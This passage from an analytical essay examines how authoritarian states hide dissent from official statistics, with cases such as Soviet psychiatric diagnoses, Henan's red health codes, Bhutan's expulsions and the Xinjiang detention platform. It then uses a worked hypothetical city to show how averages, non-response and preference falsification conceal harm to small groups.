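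Such labels could make opposition look smaller in the KGB's own statistics. A report on the KGB's 1976 meeting with the Stasi, the East German security service, treats a fall in political cases as evidence of greater stability. Arrests for slandering the state or anti-Soviet propaganda had dropped from 124 in 1973 to 89 in 1974, and the report describes half of these people as mentally ill. By that count, the country had only a few dozen sane opponents who had broken the law.

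In a 1975 memorandum, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported 1,583 convictions under the two main political articles between 1967 and 1975, down from 3,448 between 1958 and 1966. He also reported that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had "prevented" 63,108 people, meaning that it had persuaded them by various means to stop their anti-Soviet behaviour. Someone who looked only at convictions would conclude that dissent had halved.

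Doctors made these diagnoses without software, but a computer program helped expose how unusual they were. In a World Health Organization study published in 1973, the program reclassified Moscow's schizophrenia cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country. Dissidents also got victims' names to the West, and pressure from foreign psychiatrists forced the Soviet association to leave the World Psychiatric Association in 1983.

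In 1989 the Soviet government let an American delegation examine psychiatric patients. The delegation interviewed 15 people in hospital and 12 former patients and had full access to their medical records, according to the National Library of Medicine. But the authorities changed who was in hospital before the delegation arrived. The Americans had asked to see 37 people in hospital, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports that 17 of them left hospital in the three months before the visit. The delegation still found and interviewed most of those 17.

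The Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost in Psychiatry* reports that half of a group of re-examined Soviet patients had no mental illness by criteria widely accepted in the West. Human rights groups had identified these patients as dissidents, so the figure does not describe Soviet psychiatry as a whole. It also implies that some dissidents were ill, so an investigator cannot assume that every diagnosis of a critic is false.

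The practice has not disappeared. Reuters' *In Russia, dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients* (2025) cites lawyers and rights groups who describe dozens of cases and an increase since the invasion of Ukraine, though the number is still far lower than in the Soviet period. People who spoke to Meduza (2026) disagree about the cause of the increase. One says rights workers now see a steady pattern, while another thinks more political prosecutions simply lead to more psychiatric evaluations. If prisoners challenge an assessment of their sanity, the appeal may be used as evidence that they are unfit.

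### Red health codes in Henan

In the Henan case, software applied the false label. In April 2022, four rural banks in the province shut their online services, and customers could no longer withdraw their savings. Many travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

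A red code was meant for people infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts, and it restricted the holder's movement. The app thus reclassified people with a financial grievance as a danger to public health. Fewer of them could then protest in front of the banking regulator, so any count of protesters there would have been lower.

Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation after customers complained online and to the media, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports the official finding that 1,317 depositors received red codes. Of these, 446 were already in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had scanned the city's code from elsewhere. The restriction therefore reached people who might have been planning to come, as well as those who had arrived.

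The investigators blamed two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for deciding to issue the codes "without authorization" and ordering three others to carry out the decision. Caixin Global (2022) identifies Feng as executive deputy secretary of the city's politics and law commission, the Party body that oversees the police and courts, and Zhang as an official of the city's anti-epidemic authority. Feng lost his post and Zhang was demoted. Caixin describes the five people punished as four officials and an executive of a big data company, whereas Sixth Tone calls all five officials.

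The findings did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details, and several depositors doubted the report. One said that four relatives registered in her household had also received red codes. This suggests that somebody had linked bank records to household records or that the app had spread the restriction automatically, but she could not tell which. The penalties were internal Party discipline, and a Shanghai lawyer said that any legal liability would depend on further investigation.

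People chose which depositors to put on the list, and the app enforced it across the city and beyond. Nothing in the findings suggests that an algorithm picked them out as likely protesters. The deception was easy to discover because each victim could see the label, and hundreds who shared a grievance could compare their codes. Sixth Tone reported in July that red codes were still appearing in depositors' apps, so the punishments may not have ended the practice.

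### Complaints left out of a ranking

Complaints could be relabelled in the same way. Beijing's 12345 hotline takes residents' calls about local problems and passes them to the responsible offices. The city then asks callers whether the office contacted them, solved the problem and satisfied them, and ranks the offices on the results. An office's rank therefore depends on both how it treats callers and which calls the city counts.

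A fair ranking might need to exclude some complaints. A neighbourhood office cannot overturn a court judgment, so it would be unreasonable to mark it down for failing to do so when a caller demands it. But the same exclusion would help an office that labelled a complaint about a forced eviction as a "legal dispute".

The existence of a ranking does not show that Beijing's offices use exclusions to hide dissent, though they may. The scoring rules could show which exclusions officials may request and who approves them. To learn whether officials abuse the rules, a researcher would need to compare the calls received with the calls scored and check whether complaints against officials are excluded more often than complaints about heating or rubbish. If software sorted the calls, it could also exclude a whole class of complaints by a general rule, without anyone deciding to silence a particular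 caller.

### Whom Bhutan's happiness surveys could not reach

Bhutan measures its progress with a national happiness index, based on surveys of people living in the country. About two decades before the government first calculated it, a large part of the population left. Most of those who left were Lhotshampas, Nepali-speaking people from the south.

Bhutan's removal of people from its south began with a change in who counted as a citizen. A 1985 law made 1958 the cut-off for residents to qualify as citizens, and from 1988 census officials in the south asked people to prove they had lived in the country by then. Those without the right papers risked being classified as foreigners, even if they had grown up in Bhutan. The government also promoted a single national dress and culture. Protests broke out in the south in 1990, and the security forces made arrests. By the mid-1990s, around 100,000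 people were living in refugee camps in Nepal.

The refugees described being expelled, intimidated and pressured to sign forms stating that they were leaving by choice. Bhutan's government says that many of the people in the camps were illegal immigrants or had never lived in Bhutan, that others had emigrated voluntarily, and that it faced violent attacks by anti-national groups. In 2003, a joint team from Bhutan and Nepal classified most residents of one camp as voluntary emigrants and only a small percentage as victims of forced eviction. Refugees disputed the result, since a signed form doesn't show whether an official threatened the person who signed it.

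Whichever account is right, a survey of households in Bhutan could not interview people in Nepal or the many refugees who later resettled in the United States and other countries. It could interview the Lhotshampas who had stayed, so the index excluded only part of the group, the people with the most direct experience of leaving.

There is no evidence that the government expelled people to raise the index, which did not yet exist. No one can calculate how much the departures changed it, because no one carried out a comparable survey before the departures began. Officials made the decisions using census papers and citizenship rules, not automated scoring. People abroad learned of the departures from refugees who crossed the border.

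### Moving people into secure hamlets

Relocating people can directly improve a score. One example is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States began using in 1967 to track control of the countryside in South Vietnam. American advisers rated each hamlet every month on security and development. A computer turned their ratings into grades from A to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Officials could then report the share of the population living in relatively secure places.

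That share could rise because a hamlet became safer or because its people moved. A family that fled a contested village for a camp near a government-held town added to the secure population, even if it had lost its farm and the village was as dangerous as before. The same was true if soldiers forced the family to move. The figure recorded where people lived, but not whether they had chosen to be there or which side they supported.

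Commanders relocated some people and the fighting displaced others. Advisers supplied the judgements behind the ratings, and the computer only processed them. American officials and journalists questioned the ratings during the war itself. Relocation could have improved the figures, but so could the Viet Cong's heavy losses in 1968. To separate these causes, an analyst would have to follow the same hamlets and families over time.

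### Emigration as a release

Discontented people may also leave without being ordered to. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organisation or country that has disappointed you, and "voice", staying and trying to change it. If the people most likely to protest can leave easily, a government may face less opposition without persuading anyone.

In 1980, Cuba's government opened the port of Mariel to people who wanted to go to the United States, and about 125,000 left within months. Their departure removed many unhappy people from any later measure of opinion in Cuba. But the number of emigrants is not a count of dissenters, because some left to find work or join family, and the authorities also put prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats.

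Emigration could also change a survey average. The Beijing students who began reading foreign news in Chen and Yang's experiment were more likely to plan graduate study abroad. If these newly critical students leave, a survey of those who remain will include fewer informed critics. Gitmez and Sonin's model suggests that propaganda will also persuade the remaining people more easily.

Emigration can also set off protest. In East Germany in 1989, thousands of people fled through Hungary, and their departure encouraged others to demonstrate at home. Hirschman later argued that exit and voice had reinforced each other there. Visibility may partly explain why some emigration sets off protest and some doesn't. Everyone can see how many others want to leave when refugees fill trains, but a steady trickle of graduates gives those who remain little reason to think the government is failing.

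Such departures need not involve software, although it can identify people to pressure or stop at the border. Governments often know how many people leave but may know much less about why, because people may write "work" on a departure form to protect relatives who stay behind.

### Where soft control ends

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, the authorities used automated sorting to help select people for mass detention. According to a leaked police bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious" during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which in practice meant internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

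The Chinese government said that the camps were vocational centres for preventing terrorism and extremism, and its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. Calling the camps vocational centres relabelled people who could not leave as students. The label could not conceal detention on this scale, because former detainees and relatives abroad testified about it and satellite images showed walls and watchtowers.

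Like softer systems, the platform began by joining records and flagging people. It differed in how officials responded to a flag. When a flagged resident gets a visit from a grid worker, he can still go home, complain to his neighbours and perhaps petition a higher office. Once the police can put thousands of people in camps within a week, force is no longer rare, so control is no longer soft even if the software is the same.

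The detentions also made the calibration dilemma easier to ignore, because people the platform had wrongly flagged could not organise from inside a camp, and their relatives were afraid to ask where they had gone.

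## Why averages and totals miss harm to a small group

A hypothetical city can show how far a summary figure moves when a small group suffers. Every year, the city asks its million residents to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 100. Of these, 970,000 answer 70. The other 30,000, a dissenting group, answer 30 after officials delay their permits and send grid workers to their homes.

The mean of two groups is:

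mean = (1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × *g*

Here *s* is the dissenting group's share of the population, *g* is its score and *r* is everyone else's score. The city's mean is 0.97 × 70 + 0.03 × 30 = 68.8. Everyone who answers does so honestly, so none of the effects below come from feigned or adapted answers.

### Four ways the figures can improve

Suppose officials cancel the group's licences and its score falls to 10. In the same year, a new tram line raises everyone else's score by one point. The mean becomes 0.97 × 71 + 0.03 × 10 = 69.2, which is higher than before. Because the rest of the city outnumbers the group by about 32 to 1, a gain of 0.62 points for each person outside the group offsets a loss of 20 points for each person in it.

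The mean also rises, from 68.8 to 70.0, if the whole group leaves and nobody else's life changes. This composition effect equals *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times the gap between the old mean and the group's score, where *s* is the group's share of the population. Here that is 0.03 ÷ 0.97 × 38.8 = 1.2. The increase is the same whether the 30,000 people found better jobs abroad, went to prison, or fled, as many of Bhutan's Lhotshampas say they did.

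If members of the dissenting group stop answering the survey, the effect on the average is nearly the same as if they had left the city. Suppose 60% of residents in both groups normally reply. The city receives 582,000 replies from the majority and 18,000 from the dissenting group, and the observed mean is correct at 68.8. The next year, the dissenting group's response rate falls to 10%, or 3,000 replies, perhaps because its members no longer trust the survey. The observed mean rises to 69.8, even though everyone still lives in the city and feels exactly as they did before.

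The city also runs a complaints line. The city has received 10,000 complaints and resolved 8,000 of them, a rate of 80%. Officials classify 1,500 of the unresolved complaints as unreasonable and drop them from the calculation. The rate rises to 8,000 ÷ 8,500, or 94%, although no more drains or roofs have been repaired. Dropping 1,500 complaints at random would have removed about 1,200 resolved ones and 300 unresolved ones, and the rate would have stayed at about 80%.

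These effects can combine. If the group's score falls to 10 and its response rate falls to 10%, the true mean drops from 68.8 to 68.2 while the observed mean rises to 69.7.

The mean can even rise when both groups become less satisfied. Suppose 25,000 members of the dissenting group leave, average satisfaction among the 5,000 who stay falls from 30 to 28, and everyone else's falls from 70 to 69.5. The mean rises from 68.8 to 69.3. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a higher share of patients died in Italy than in China overall, but a higher share died in China within every age group. Such reversals can happen because an overall figure weights each subgroup by its share of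 the population, and those shares can differ between the two cases being compared. If the dissenting group had kept its 3% share, the city's mean would have fallen.

### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

Few cities can survey everyone every year, so suppose this one interviews 1,000 residents chosen at random. Real answers would not all be exactly 30 or 70, so suppose also that scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the mean) of 20. The margin of error is then 1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,000, or about 1.2 points. About 95 in 100 such surveys would give an average within that distance of the city's true average.

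A 20-point loss throughout the dissenting group lowers the true mean by only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points. Officials could not distinguish this drop from chance, even if nobody else had gained anything. If they compare this year's survey with last year's, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.8 points, because both surveys contain random error.

Reporting the group separately would solve the problem as long as its members answer. About 30 of the 1,000 respondents would belong to it. Their mean would have a margin of error of about 7 points, or 10 for a comparison between two years, so a fall in that mean from 30 to 10 would be clear.

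If most of the group has stopped answering the survey, however, only about five of the 1,000 respondents will belong to it. The margin of error for comparing those five with the previous year's 30 is about 19 points, so a 20-point fall would barely exceed it. The real uncertainty is even greater, because five answers are too few to show reliably how much the group's members differ, and the people who still reply may be the least frightened or the least unhappy.

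### Why a bigger survey may not help

A larger sample reduces random error but does nothing about people who refuse to answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed the difference between a survey's mean and the true mean as a product of three quantities:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that answers, *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *ρ* is the correlation between answering the survey and the score a person would give. *ρ* is positive if satisfied people are more likely to answer. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for surveys without random selection, explains that random selection keeps *ρ* close to zero in a large population. Surveys without it lack this protection, and a random sample loses some of the protection when people refuse to take part.

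In the city, the survey result is off by 1.0 point because the group doesn't answer. If the city sent the survey to everyone and received 585,000 replies, the usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.05 points. Officials would then report satisfaction as 69.8, plus or minus 0.05, when the true figure is 68.8. A perfectly random sample of about 400 people, all of whom responded, would typically be off by as much. In a survey with only 1,000 replies, a correlation of 0.0016 between answering and satisfaction would cause the same error.

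Correlations of this size occur in practice. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 American presidential election. The pollster had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the sample still contained too few Trump voters. After correction for turnout, the average correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0030. A random sample of 19 people would have given about as accurate an estimate of Trump's vote share in Texas as the survey's 4,222 respondents there, and a random sample of 13 would have matched the 4,035 respondents in California.

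Those two figures overstate the effect of silence, because they include respondents who did not go on to vote. Trump voters were also about half of the electorate, not a small dissenting group. But the case shows that matching people on visible characteristics may not correct for differences in their willingness to answer. The survey's final weights used the election result to remove most of the error, but a city without free elections has no comparable result to check its survey against.

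Very large health surveys have had similar problems, and *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) measures their errors with the same approach. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend one of the pandemic surveys criticised in this way. They object that Meng's framework measures only how well a survey estimates a single figure for a population, and does not allow for errors in the answers themselves. A biased survey can still be useful for other purposes, such as tracking changes when its bias stays constant. In the invented city, though, the bias appears between one survey and the next, so the surveys show a false change.

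It is less certain that dissenters actually fall silent, and evidence from Russia is mixed. Vyrskaia, Tkachenko and Martynova (2025), in *Want to be heard*, analysed records from 42 phone polls between 2016 and 2024. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people in regions with more potential for protest were less likely to take part. During the war, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Political topics reduced cooperation in wartime but increased it in regions with more potential for protest, and the researchers suggest that polls there gave people another way to express themselves politically. Because the study compares regions, it cannot show whether dissenters within a region answered.

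Rosenfeld (2022), in *Survey Research in Russia*, reports that response rates to the Levada Center, the country's most prominent independent pollster, stayed roughly stable in the first months after the invasion. She adds that a stable overall rate could hide a rise in some groups and a fall in others. In surveys by the state pollster VCIOM, for example, the share of young respondents fell from about 7% to 6%. Even a large fall in one group might barely change the overall rate, which in the invented city drops only from 60% to 58.5% when most of the dissenting group stops answering.

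Researchers can partly correct for refusals by giving more weight to people who agreed only reluctantly to take part. *Does refusal bias influence the measurement of Chinese political trust?* applies this method to a nationwide survey from the winter of 2012–13 and finds that it gives a more accurate estimate of Communist Party membership. The method assumes that people who refuse resemble those who almost refused, which is plausible if both groups are busy but less so if the refusers are afraid.

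### Totals, medians, minimums and inequality indices

Another summary statistic might detect harm that the mean misses. The table applies five such statistics to the city. Each resolved complaint counts as 1 and each unresolved one as 0. For silence, the total is the observed mean multiplied by the population.

| Statistic | At the start | After offsetting | After removal | After silence | Complaints, before and after exclusion |
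|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 80%, then 94% |
| Total | 68.8 million | 69.2 million | 67.9 million | 69.8 million | 8,000, then 8,000 |
| Median | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 1, then 1 |
| Minimum | 30 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 0, then 0 |
| Gini index | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.20, then 0.06 |

Only the total gets worse when the group leaves. It falls by the 900,000 points that 30,000 people with a score of 30 each contributed. The mean is calculated only over the people who remain, so those who left no longer affect it.

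Even the total can miss a removal. If 12,900 newcomers with a score of 70 move into the city, they make up for all the points the 30,000 contributed. The total also depends on where the scale puts zero. *Population Ethics*, an introduction to the philosophy of comparing populations, gives a population's value under the total view as *N* × *Q*, the number of people times their average well-being. Critical-level theories use *N* × (*Q* − *α*) instead, so a person adds value only if her well-being is above *α*. If *α* is 40, the dissenting group contributes −300,000 points, and removing it raises the city's total from 28.8 million to 29.1 million. A total therefore falls after a removal only if the people removed were above the zero point, and a satisfaction survey does not establish where that point should be.

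The median is the score of the person in the middle, who belongs to the majority. Any group smaller than half the population could fall to zero without changing the median.

The minimum falls sharply when the group's score drops to 10. But it rises from 30 to 70 if the group leaves, so an official judged by the minimum would have more reason to expel unhappy people than one judged by the mean. The minimum also works poorly in real surveys because it depends on one person's answer, and in a large sample somebody will nearly always answer 0, whether conditions are good or bad.

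The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same score to nearly 1 when one person has everything. With two groups, it equals the worse-off group's share of the population minus its share of total satisfaction. It rises from 0.017 to 0.026 after offsetting, which correctly indicates that the group has fallen further behind. But it misses the harm when the group is removed from the city, because it falls to 0 once the remaining residents all have the same score.

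None of the five statistics gets worse after silence or exclusion, because each uses only the replies and complaints that remain in the record. The number of cases is a better clue because it falls. Removal reduces the city's residents from a million to 970,000, silence reduces replies from 600,000 to 585,000, and exclusion reduces scored complaints from 10,000 to 8,500. Offsetting leaves these counts unchanged, so only a separate figure for the group, or a measure sensitive to its share, would reveal it.

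### When a death improves the average

A mean rises whenever someone below it is no longer counted. Philosophers use this fact in a standard objection to average utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if its average well-being is higher. In 1982, Thomas Hurka argued that the view requires people to kill anyone who will be less happy than average from now on.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, restates the objection without involving killing, which would have bad side effects of its own. He explains that, on the average view, the immediate death of a person who will stay below average seems to make things better. This is hard to accept when the average is high. In the invented city, the death of a resident with a score of 60 would raise the mean, even though she may be enjoying her life.

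Grill, who defends a version of the average view, replies that the average should cover well-being over whole lives. Dying early usually makes a person's life worse as a whole, so it lowers that average. The exception is someone whose remaining years would have made her life worse overall.

This reply works only if a short life does not count for less than a long one. In Grill's example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90. Another could live to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 50, or die at 70 with 48. Averaging the lifetime well-being of the people alive in each year, then adding up the yearly averages, gives 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70. The early death gives the higher total because the less fortunate person is missing from the last ten averages. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the period when it began. In *Egyptians,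 Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reject his view partly because the value of adding a life would still depend on other lives that seem irrelevant to it.

The city's survey has the fault that Grill's version was meant to remove, because each year officials average the current satisfaction of only the people who are still there. His reply may successfully defend an average view in ethics, but it doesn't defend official figures calculated this way.

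Poverty statistics have the same problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that when a poor person dies, measured poverty falls. This is true of both the head-count ratio, which is the share of people below the poverty line, and indices designed to give more weight to the poorest people. A common family of these indices takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, raises it to a power, and averages the results over the whole population.

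The invented city could use such an index, with the line set at a satisfaction score of 40. When the dissenting group's score falls from 30 to 10, each member's shortfall grows from a quarter of the line to three-quarters. The share of residents below the line stays at 3%, but an index that squares the shortfall becomes nine times as large. If all 30,000 members of the group then die or leave the city, both measures drop to zero.

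Kanbur and Mukherjee propose that poverty measures include everyone who would be alive today if they had lived to a normal age, such as 80, and assign an income to those who died early. Suppose a village always has one rich resident and one poor one, but the rich live to 80 and the poor to 40. The ordinary poverty rate is one in two. The adjusted rate is two in three, because it also counts a second poor person who would be alive if the poor lived to 80.

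Counting dead people in a poverty measure requires choosing an income to assign to them. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) did this for old-age poverty in 11 European economies and found that the results varied with the income chosen. People who left a city alive are conceptually easier to include, because they could report their own satisfaction if the city could reach them, but a city that expelled them has little reason to ask.

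### How large a loss the mean can show

Aggregates are still useful, and a misleading one does not prove that anybody cheated. The tram line in the example did improve the lives of 970,000 people. Satisfaction surveys can also expose problems that economic figures miss. In its guidelines for governments, the OECD (2025) argues that policymakers who do not collect such data may miss signs of growing dissatisfaction or unrest. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD member countries, most of them wealthy, asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys.

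Such surveys are good at detecting widespread harm. If every resident of the invented city loses five points, the mean falls by five points, and a sample of 1,000 will show it clearly. When only one group is harmed, the mean falls by the group's share of the population multiplied by its average loss, so a smaller group must lose more before the survey can detect it. The table gives the loss at which the change in the mean equals the margin of error, assuming that the group keeps answering the survey and nobody else's satisfaction changes.

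| Share of the population harmed | Loss needed, if the earlier mean is known exactly | Loss needed, if the earlier mean comes from another survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 12 points | 18 points |
| 3% | 41 points | 58 points |

Even at these thresholds, a survey would detect the loss only about half the time, because random error is as likely to make the fall look smaller as larger. For a 20-point loss, the group would have to be at least 6% of the population if the earlier mean were known exactly, or 9% if it came from another survey.

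The city's dissenting group cannot reach the threshold. It makes up 3% of the population and starts at 30, so if every member fell to zero, the mean would drop by only 0.9 points. Surveying 10,000 people each year would shrink the margin for comparing two years to about 0.55 points, which is small enough to detect that drop. But a one-point gain for everyone else would still hide it.

Survey researchers can interview extra people from small groups and report their answers separately. Rosenfeld considers these extra samples essential for studying small groups that may matter politically. This is easy for a district or an age group but harder for a dissenting group, because someone would first have to list its members, and the police could use that list too.

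## When reported satisfaction is feigned, adapted or blind to freedom

Suppose all million residents of the invented city answered a survey. The 30,000 dissenters, whose true score is 30, might say 70 because they feared what officials would do with a low answer. The mean would then be 70.0, the same as if they had all left. Or they might have lowered their hopes until 70 was their honest answer. Even an honest 70 from someone with high hopes would not show whether officials could take away her livelihood tomorrow.

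### Private views and public answers

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) set out to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone but look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere for him to live after his permission to stay in France expired the following spring.

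Kuran's explanation is preference falsification. In his model, each person has a private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, and a public one. In choosing what to say publicly, she weighs her reputation against her integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the number of supporters, but saying something she doesn't believe is psychologically uncomfortable. She ignores her effect on who governs because one voice is too small to matter.

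A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a collapse can happen. Let *x* be a resident's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. Let *S* be the share of residents she expects to oppose the government openly. Praising the government gives her a reputation worth 1 − *S* and integrity worth 1 − *x*. Opposing it gives her *S* and *x*. She therefore speaks out if:

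*S* + *x* > 1

Now take a town of 100 residents:

| Residents | Private view (*x*) | They speak out if they expect open opposition above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 70% |

As long as everyone expects silence, nobody speaks out. A poll would find 100% support for the government, although 80 of the 100 residents privately prefer the opposition. Then a small demonstration convinces people that 12% will speak out. The 20 angriest join, which is enough to bring out the next 30. Open opposition is now 50%, so the next 30 join, followed by the last 20, who still prefer the government but now hide it.

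A small difference in private views could have stopped the protest from spreading. If the second group's view had been 0.75 instead of 0.85, its members would have waited until they expected more than 25% to speak out, and the protest would have ended with the first 20 people. The poll beforehand would have shown 100% support in either case.

Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the share of people a revolution would win over minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. The town in the table scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A town whose residents all sincerely supported the government would look just as calm but score 0. Discontent alone therefore predicts little, and Kuran cites research that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

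The theory is hard to refute with public evidence. It attributes a government's sudden fall to hidden discontent, but it also fits a government's survival, since discontent may exist without having been triggered yet, or may not exist at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need some way to measure private views.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person says how many she agrees with but not which ones. The other group sees the same list plus "I support the government". Suppose the control group averages 2.0 and the other group averages 2.6. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the extra statement, so the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% support the government. If 90%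 say they support it when an interviewer asks directly, the gap of 30 percentage points is an estimate of preference falsification.

The method doesn't protect everyone. A respondent who opposes the government and agrees with none of the harmless statements would have to answer 0, which reveals her opposition. If she says 1 to be safe, her answer inflates the estimate of the government's support.

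The estimates are also imprecise. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half in each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. For a direct question to the same 1,000 people it would be about 3 points, and a list experiment would need nearly 17,000 people to match that. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analyses this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A list experiment reduces the bias that a direct question may have, but adds random error. With a margin of 12 points, researchers cannot tell whether a dissenting group is 3% of the population or does not exist.

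### Results from Russia and China

The Russian estimates come from the team whose work on Putin's approval in early 2015 suggested that his support was mostly real. In *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, with about 1,600 respondents in each of the earlier waves. They used lists of other politicians and, in 2022, also a list of everyday statements. For China, Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, just after the government removed the limit on presidential terms. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, used two large face-to-face surveys. One asked directly about county officials, and the other used a list.

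| Place, date and opinion | Direct question | List experiment | 95% range of the list estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, January 2015, supports Putin | 86% | 81% or 79% | 70–91% or 69–89% | Frye and colleagues |
| Russia, March 2021, supports Putin | 63% | 40% or 44% | 30–50% or 36–53% | Frye and colleagues |
| Russia, June 2022, supports Putin | 84% | 63% or 55% | 54–72% or 46–64% | Frye and colleagues |
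| China, 2018, trusts central government | 90% | 77% | 56–97% | Nicholson and Huang |
| China, 2018, trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 46–88% | Nicholson and Huang |
| China, 2018, supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 18–57% | Nicholson and Huang |
| China, 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list), trusts county officials | 38% | 23% | 18–28% | Li and colleagues |

Where the table gives two list estimates, the researchers used two different lists. The term limit figures leave out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question.

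List experiments from 2021, which imply that about 20% of Russians were lying about Putin, may overstate the share who lied. Frye and colleagues found similar gaps when they ran the same kind of experiment on leaders whom Russians have little reason to fear discussing. In March 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, but the estimate from the list experiment was 34%. That 22-point gap is about as large as the gaps for Putin in the same month. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, was also 22 points lower in the list experiment.

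Frye and colleagues therefore suspect artificial deflation, in which people count fewer items than they agree with as a list gets longer. If the lists deflated Putin's support as much as Castro's, fear explains little of the gap. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. The same reasoning implies that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had more support than people admitted, because his list and direct estimates were both around 20% in early 2021 and correcting for deflation would raise the list estimate.

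Nicholson and Huang did not report a similar check with harmless figures, so artificial deflation may account for part of their gaps too. They conclude that a majority of Chinese people trusted the central government even after correction for exaggeration. In other studies they cite, estimates of the exaggeration range from 4 points, in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, to 28 points, in an online sample.

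Fear may not be the only reason for exaggeration. Respondents who habitually adjusted their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other respondents did, which suggests that politeness or convention also played a part. People with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes did not. Nicholson and Huang had expected this, reasoning that richer people have more to lose. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, writes that some Chinese respondents treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. He thinks expressed support for the Communist Party is almost certainly inflated, but that the Party still has broad support.

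Preference falsification can also mislead researchers about what makes a government popular. In the direct answers that Li and colleagues analysed, people with health insurance or a pension were more likely to say they trusted county officials. This relationship disappeared in the list experiment, which had 12,156 respondents. Perhaps people learned from welfare programmes what to say about officials without coming to trust them more. But the two surveys had different respondents and took place in different years, and one used a scale from 0 to 10 while the other used a count of trusted groups, so the design could explain some of the difference.

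All these surveys asked about politics. People probably have less reason to lie about their satisfaction with life, unless officials treat unhappiness as criticism. A constant exaggeration would also matter less to a government that tracks changes, but fear can make the exaggeration grow. Jiang and Yang (2015) studied a nationwide survey that coincided by chance with a 2006 political purge in Shanghai. They combined answers to several questions into one measure of expressed support and another of actual support. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose sharply while their estimate of actual support fell. A dashboard that showed only expressed support would have made the purge look successful.

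### Wants that adjust to what people can have

A list experiment can reveal only opinions that people know they hold. Suppose a teacher wants to start a newspaper, and the city refuses her a licence every year for ten years. At first she is angry and rates her life at 40. By the tenth year she thinks newspapers are a nuisance and sincerely rates her life at 70, so she would give the same answer in a secret ballot.

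The philosopher Jon Elster analysed such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He objects to utilitarianism, the view that societies should maximise the satisfaction of people's wants. If a restriction can create the wants that people then satisfy, their satisfaction cannot show that the restriction was harmless.

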